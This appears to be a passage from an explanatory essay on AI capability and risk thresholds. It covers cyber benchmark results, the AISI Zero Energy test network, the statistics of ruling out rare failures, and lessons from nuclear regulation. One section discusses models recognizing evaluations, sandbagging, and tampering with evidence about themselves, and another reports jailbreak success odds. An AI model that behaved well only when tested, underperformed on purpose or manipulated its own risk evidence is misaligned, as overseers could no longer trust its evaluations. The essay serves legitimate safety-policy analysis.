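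The rewrite also weakened what Anthropic promised to do alone. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company to keeping risks "below acceptable levels". The new version recommends strict standards for the whole industry but says the company can't commit to meeting all of them by itself, because less careful competitors might then set the pace of development. Better tests would not resolve this concern about competition.

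The number that remains in the AI research threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is hard to apply. Anthropic gives an example in which a year of normal progress triples both the compute used and the efficiency of training, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. But progress might stay at ninefold even with AI tools speeding up research, if something else slowed it down. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this would not count, because progress might then continue at the same rate. To apply the threshold, its staff have to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which no test of the model can measure.

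An argued case can include evidence that a fixed test would miss. It also gives a company more room to reach the conclusion it wants, much as McNamara kept nearly the same missile force while its justification changed. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be "very different from another's". Its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision, although the board and the company's trust must also approve when the case rests heavily on the risks from other companies' models. A company could still release a model that exceeded a score fixed in advance, but everyone could see that the company had changed its limit.

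### One model, five scores

Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, show how hard it would be to choose that score. The tests below all measure how well the model can find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The first three results come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the fourth comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, carried out with OpenAI.

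| Test | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% |
| FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 challenges, or 38% |
| Zero Energy, a simulated company network | 11 of 11 completed runs |

If a regulator had set the limit at 50 percent, the model would have been too dangerous on two of these tests and acceptable on the other three. The scores are all accurate, but the tests cover different tasks, and a score of 50 percent doesn't correspond to a known amount of harm on any of them.

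ExploitBench had also become saturated, meaning that the best models scored so high that their scores no longer showed differences between them or further gains in skill. Testers can replace the old questions with harder ones, as they did here, but then this year's 39 percent can't be compared with last year's scores, and any cut-off has to be set again.

Low scores are also hard to interpret because a model that fails to break into a network may only have lacked the right tools or enough time. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model might do in the real world. This is a problem for safety policies, because a company that wants to release a model without extra safeguards relies on such failures as evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

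### The network that no model was supposed to beat

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a test network called Zero Energy because models were beating its easier networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy had stronger defenses, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

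The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to "hold for a lot longer", its chief executive wrote in a post included in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Each model started without a password and had to recover the encoded password of an administrator in the fictional company's research department. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

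Alert thresholds work best when scores rise gradually. On this test they jumped from 0 to 100 percent between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so an alert at 20 percent would have gone off only when the model was already succeeding every time. On Irregular's test, the increase between the same two models was more gradual, from 34 solved challenges to 86.

A dozen runs are also too few to show that a model will reliably fail. A model that fails 12 independent attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 22 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With that success rate, a criminal who made ten attempts would have a 92 percent chance of getting in at least once.

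The institute's test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The network had automatic protection software, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders. Such monitoring might have detected an attack that lasted 15 hours. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

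Other limits of the test probably made the models look weaker. The models worked without human guidance, and the institute thought that better tools or a larger budget could improve their results. Zero Energy also had no real employees to trick and no neglected old equipment, which help attackers in many companies. The test's limits therefore probably bias the score in both directions, and nobody can correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

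The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical. That seems reasonable, since the models formed and tested hypotheses and built some of their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. But the setup error matters because it let the models skip part of an attack, and OpenAI's definition of Critical involves carrying out a complete attack on a hardened target.

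OpenAI had been cautious before it had this evidence. It had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and said, while still testing GPT-6.2 Astra, that it could not "rule out" the Critical level. It then launched Astra in November 2026 with a Critical rating. Like the compute thresholds in current laws, the rating triggered more precautions, and the decision to release depended on how well OpenAI thought those precautions worked. The institute had tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so its results could not show whether OpenAI was right.

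### Models that recognize a test

An AI model might behave differently because someone is testing it, unlike a bomber or a missile. In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. The figure for the human comparison group was 92 percent, but models have improved a great deal since the study.

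A model that can recognize tests could behave well only when it detects one. It could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Recognizing tests doesn't prove that a model does either, but it gives testers another possible explanation for a reassuring result, and more tests of the same kind won't rule that explanation out.

OpenAI says it would respond to sandbagging by finding ways to draw out a model's real ability or by assuming a cautious upper limit on it. Anthropic says it can't make guarantees about a technology "that may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments and could then tamper with the evidence about themselves.

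### Setting a maximum probability

Capability thresholds don't specify how much danger a given ability creates. A risk threshold limits the danger directly by stating the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. "Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, argues that companies should use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable.

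A regulator might decide that an AI model may add at most a 1 percent chance per year of a successful biological weapons attack. If analysts estimate that 200 people a year would seriously attempt one, the model can raise each person's chance of success by no more than 1 in 20,000, since 200 × 1/20,000 is 1 percent. Experts would try to describe the kind of help that would have this effect, and the company would test whether the model provides it.

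If the number of people trying is really 20, the limit on the model's help loosens tenfold, to 1 in 2,000. The analysts' guess about other people's intentions therefore matters as much as anything the company can learn from testing the model. McNamara's analysts also had to guess at the intentions of Soviet leaders.

Working from risk has an advantage because analysts must consider how many people would try to cause harm and what safeguards they would face. They can also count benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says companies have to weigh how much the same cyber skills help defenders. A capability threshold alone would treat a model that mostly helps defenders the same as one that mostly helps criminals.

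Koessler and colleagues thought regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk. A company that earns money from a model while the public bears most of the risk has a reason to set a high limit.

In December 2025 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked companies for proof that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He complained that they instead admitted the risk might be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and that they could neither justify nor improve those figures.

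His limit is less extreme than it sounds. If losing control of AI killed all eight billion people, an annual chance of one in a hundred million would still amount to 80 expected deaths a year. The greater difficulty is deciding what would count as proof. Mathematicians can prove that a program never writes outside its assigned memory because they can define that exactly, but nobody has an equally exact definition of "does not cause a catastrophe" that covers everything people might do with an AI system.

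### Three million clean trials

If a proof is unavailable, the obvious alternative is to run the system many times and see whether it fails. Suppose each trial has a probability p of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

(1 − p)^n

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs to run enough trials that a system with failure rate p would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all. For small values of p, that takes about 3/p trials without a failure. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996.

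| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | About 300 million |

A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below one in a million from about three million to about 4.7 million. If every trial cost as much as a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, three million would cost about $500 million. Cheaper tests can be much larger. An OpenAI safety page describes a simulation of GPT-6 Astra that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Even if the tasks were independent and the model behaved perfectly on all of them, this would only show that it misbehaves on fewer than about one in 18,000 tasks.

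Russell's limit is a rate per year, so the tester would need 300 million trials, each lasting a year. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out the same problem in engineering, where testing could not show that flight software met a target of one failure in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, that testing would take over 340,000 years.

Running many copies of a model at once doesn't solve this, because they all have the same flaws. Three million slightly reworded versions of the same 100 questions aren't three million independent trials either. If the model handles one version well, it will probably handle the others well too, so the tester may learn little more than 100 trials could show.

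The formula also holds only if the trials resemble future use. A test in 2026 can't include software that people will write in 2027, or tools that companies will later connect to the model. If the model recognizes 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well when it recognizes one, only 300,000 of the three million trials are informative. That is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, not 1 in a million. A model that recognized every test could pass any number of them and still fail in real use.

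Attackers break the assumption in a different way, because they look for failures on purpose. A filter might let through only one dangerous request in a million, but an attacker who finds that request can send it again and tell other people about it. OpenAI reports that in tests using known tricks for getting around safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each try had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

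Real attempts are not independent. A trick that fails once may keep failing, and OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts suspicious ones. But a determined attacker can learn from each refusal. The refusal rate is useful for comparing the two models but is a poor estimate of the chance that someone will eventually succeed.

### How nuclear regulators use probabilities

Russell compared his limit to what regulators require of nuclear reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. One goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. For everyday use, the commission's staff translate the goals into simpler targets. Serious damage to a reactor's core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radiation less than once in 100,000.

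Engineers have to estimate whether a reactor meets the first target, because they can't run one for 30,000 years to check. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, work out roughly how often each happens, and multiply by the chance that each safety system fails to respond. This works reasonably well for pumps and valves because plants have used thousands of them for decades and recorded the failures.

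Calculating the probability of an accident works less well when one event can disable several systems. If two backup generators each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both makes the total about 11 times as high. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out most of the backup power at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, five cores have been lost in roughly 20,000 years of reactor operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 years. That rate is more than twice the American target, although only Three Mile Island was under American rules.

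American regulators therefore don't rely on the calculation alone. They require a plant to survive the failure of any single important safety component and to have a strong building around the reactor, even if the building will probably never be needed according to the calculation. They use the probabilities to find weak points and decide where extra protection is worth the money.

AI companies also use several layers of protection, including training models to refuse, filtering requests and watching for suspicious accounts. But they have no long record of how often each layer fails, and a trick that gets past the model may also get past the filter. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates together could therefore underestimate the chance that every layer fails, as one who forgot the flood would.

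The commission left sabotage out of its 1986 goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk, but it still requires plants to have armed guards and tests them with mock attacks. Deliberate misuse of AI is a similar problem, and an AI safety goal that covered only accidents would leave out much of what worries the companies. Regulators could likewise hire people to attack a company's safeguards, without claiming that the results give a probability.

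### What a number can expose

Defenders of explicit probabilities reply that people who avoid them still estimate risk. Two officials may agree that a model's risk is "low" when one means 1 in 1,000 and the other means 1 in a million. They will discover they disagree only if they write the numbers down. Kaysen's case against 1,200 missiles also depended on written assumptions.

The history of reactor safety supports this reply. A large study for the commission in 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor. Reviewers found that it had badly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of human errors partly melted a core at Three Mile Island. The study's total was unreliable, but in calculating it Rasmussen's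 team had correctly identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as greater dangers than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on.

Rough estimates can also be good enough for some decisions. Suppose releasing a model would bring $10 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion. On those figures alone, release makes sense only if the chance of the accident is below 1 percent, and experts may be able to judge whether it is. If the accident would cost $1,000 trillion, the chance has to be below 1 in 100,000. Experts who can't tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million can't say whether the model meets that limit, so a company that releases it is gambling, whatever its test scores.

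A probability given without reasons does little to show that an AI system is safe enough. If an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent without explaining why, nobody can check the reasoning for weak assumptions. Anthropic says its new risk reports will "quantify risk" across the models it has released. Those figures could be useful to outsiders if the reports also explained how many attackers the company assumed, which safeguards it expected to fail together, and what evidence would change its estimates.
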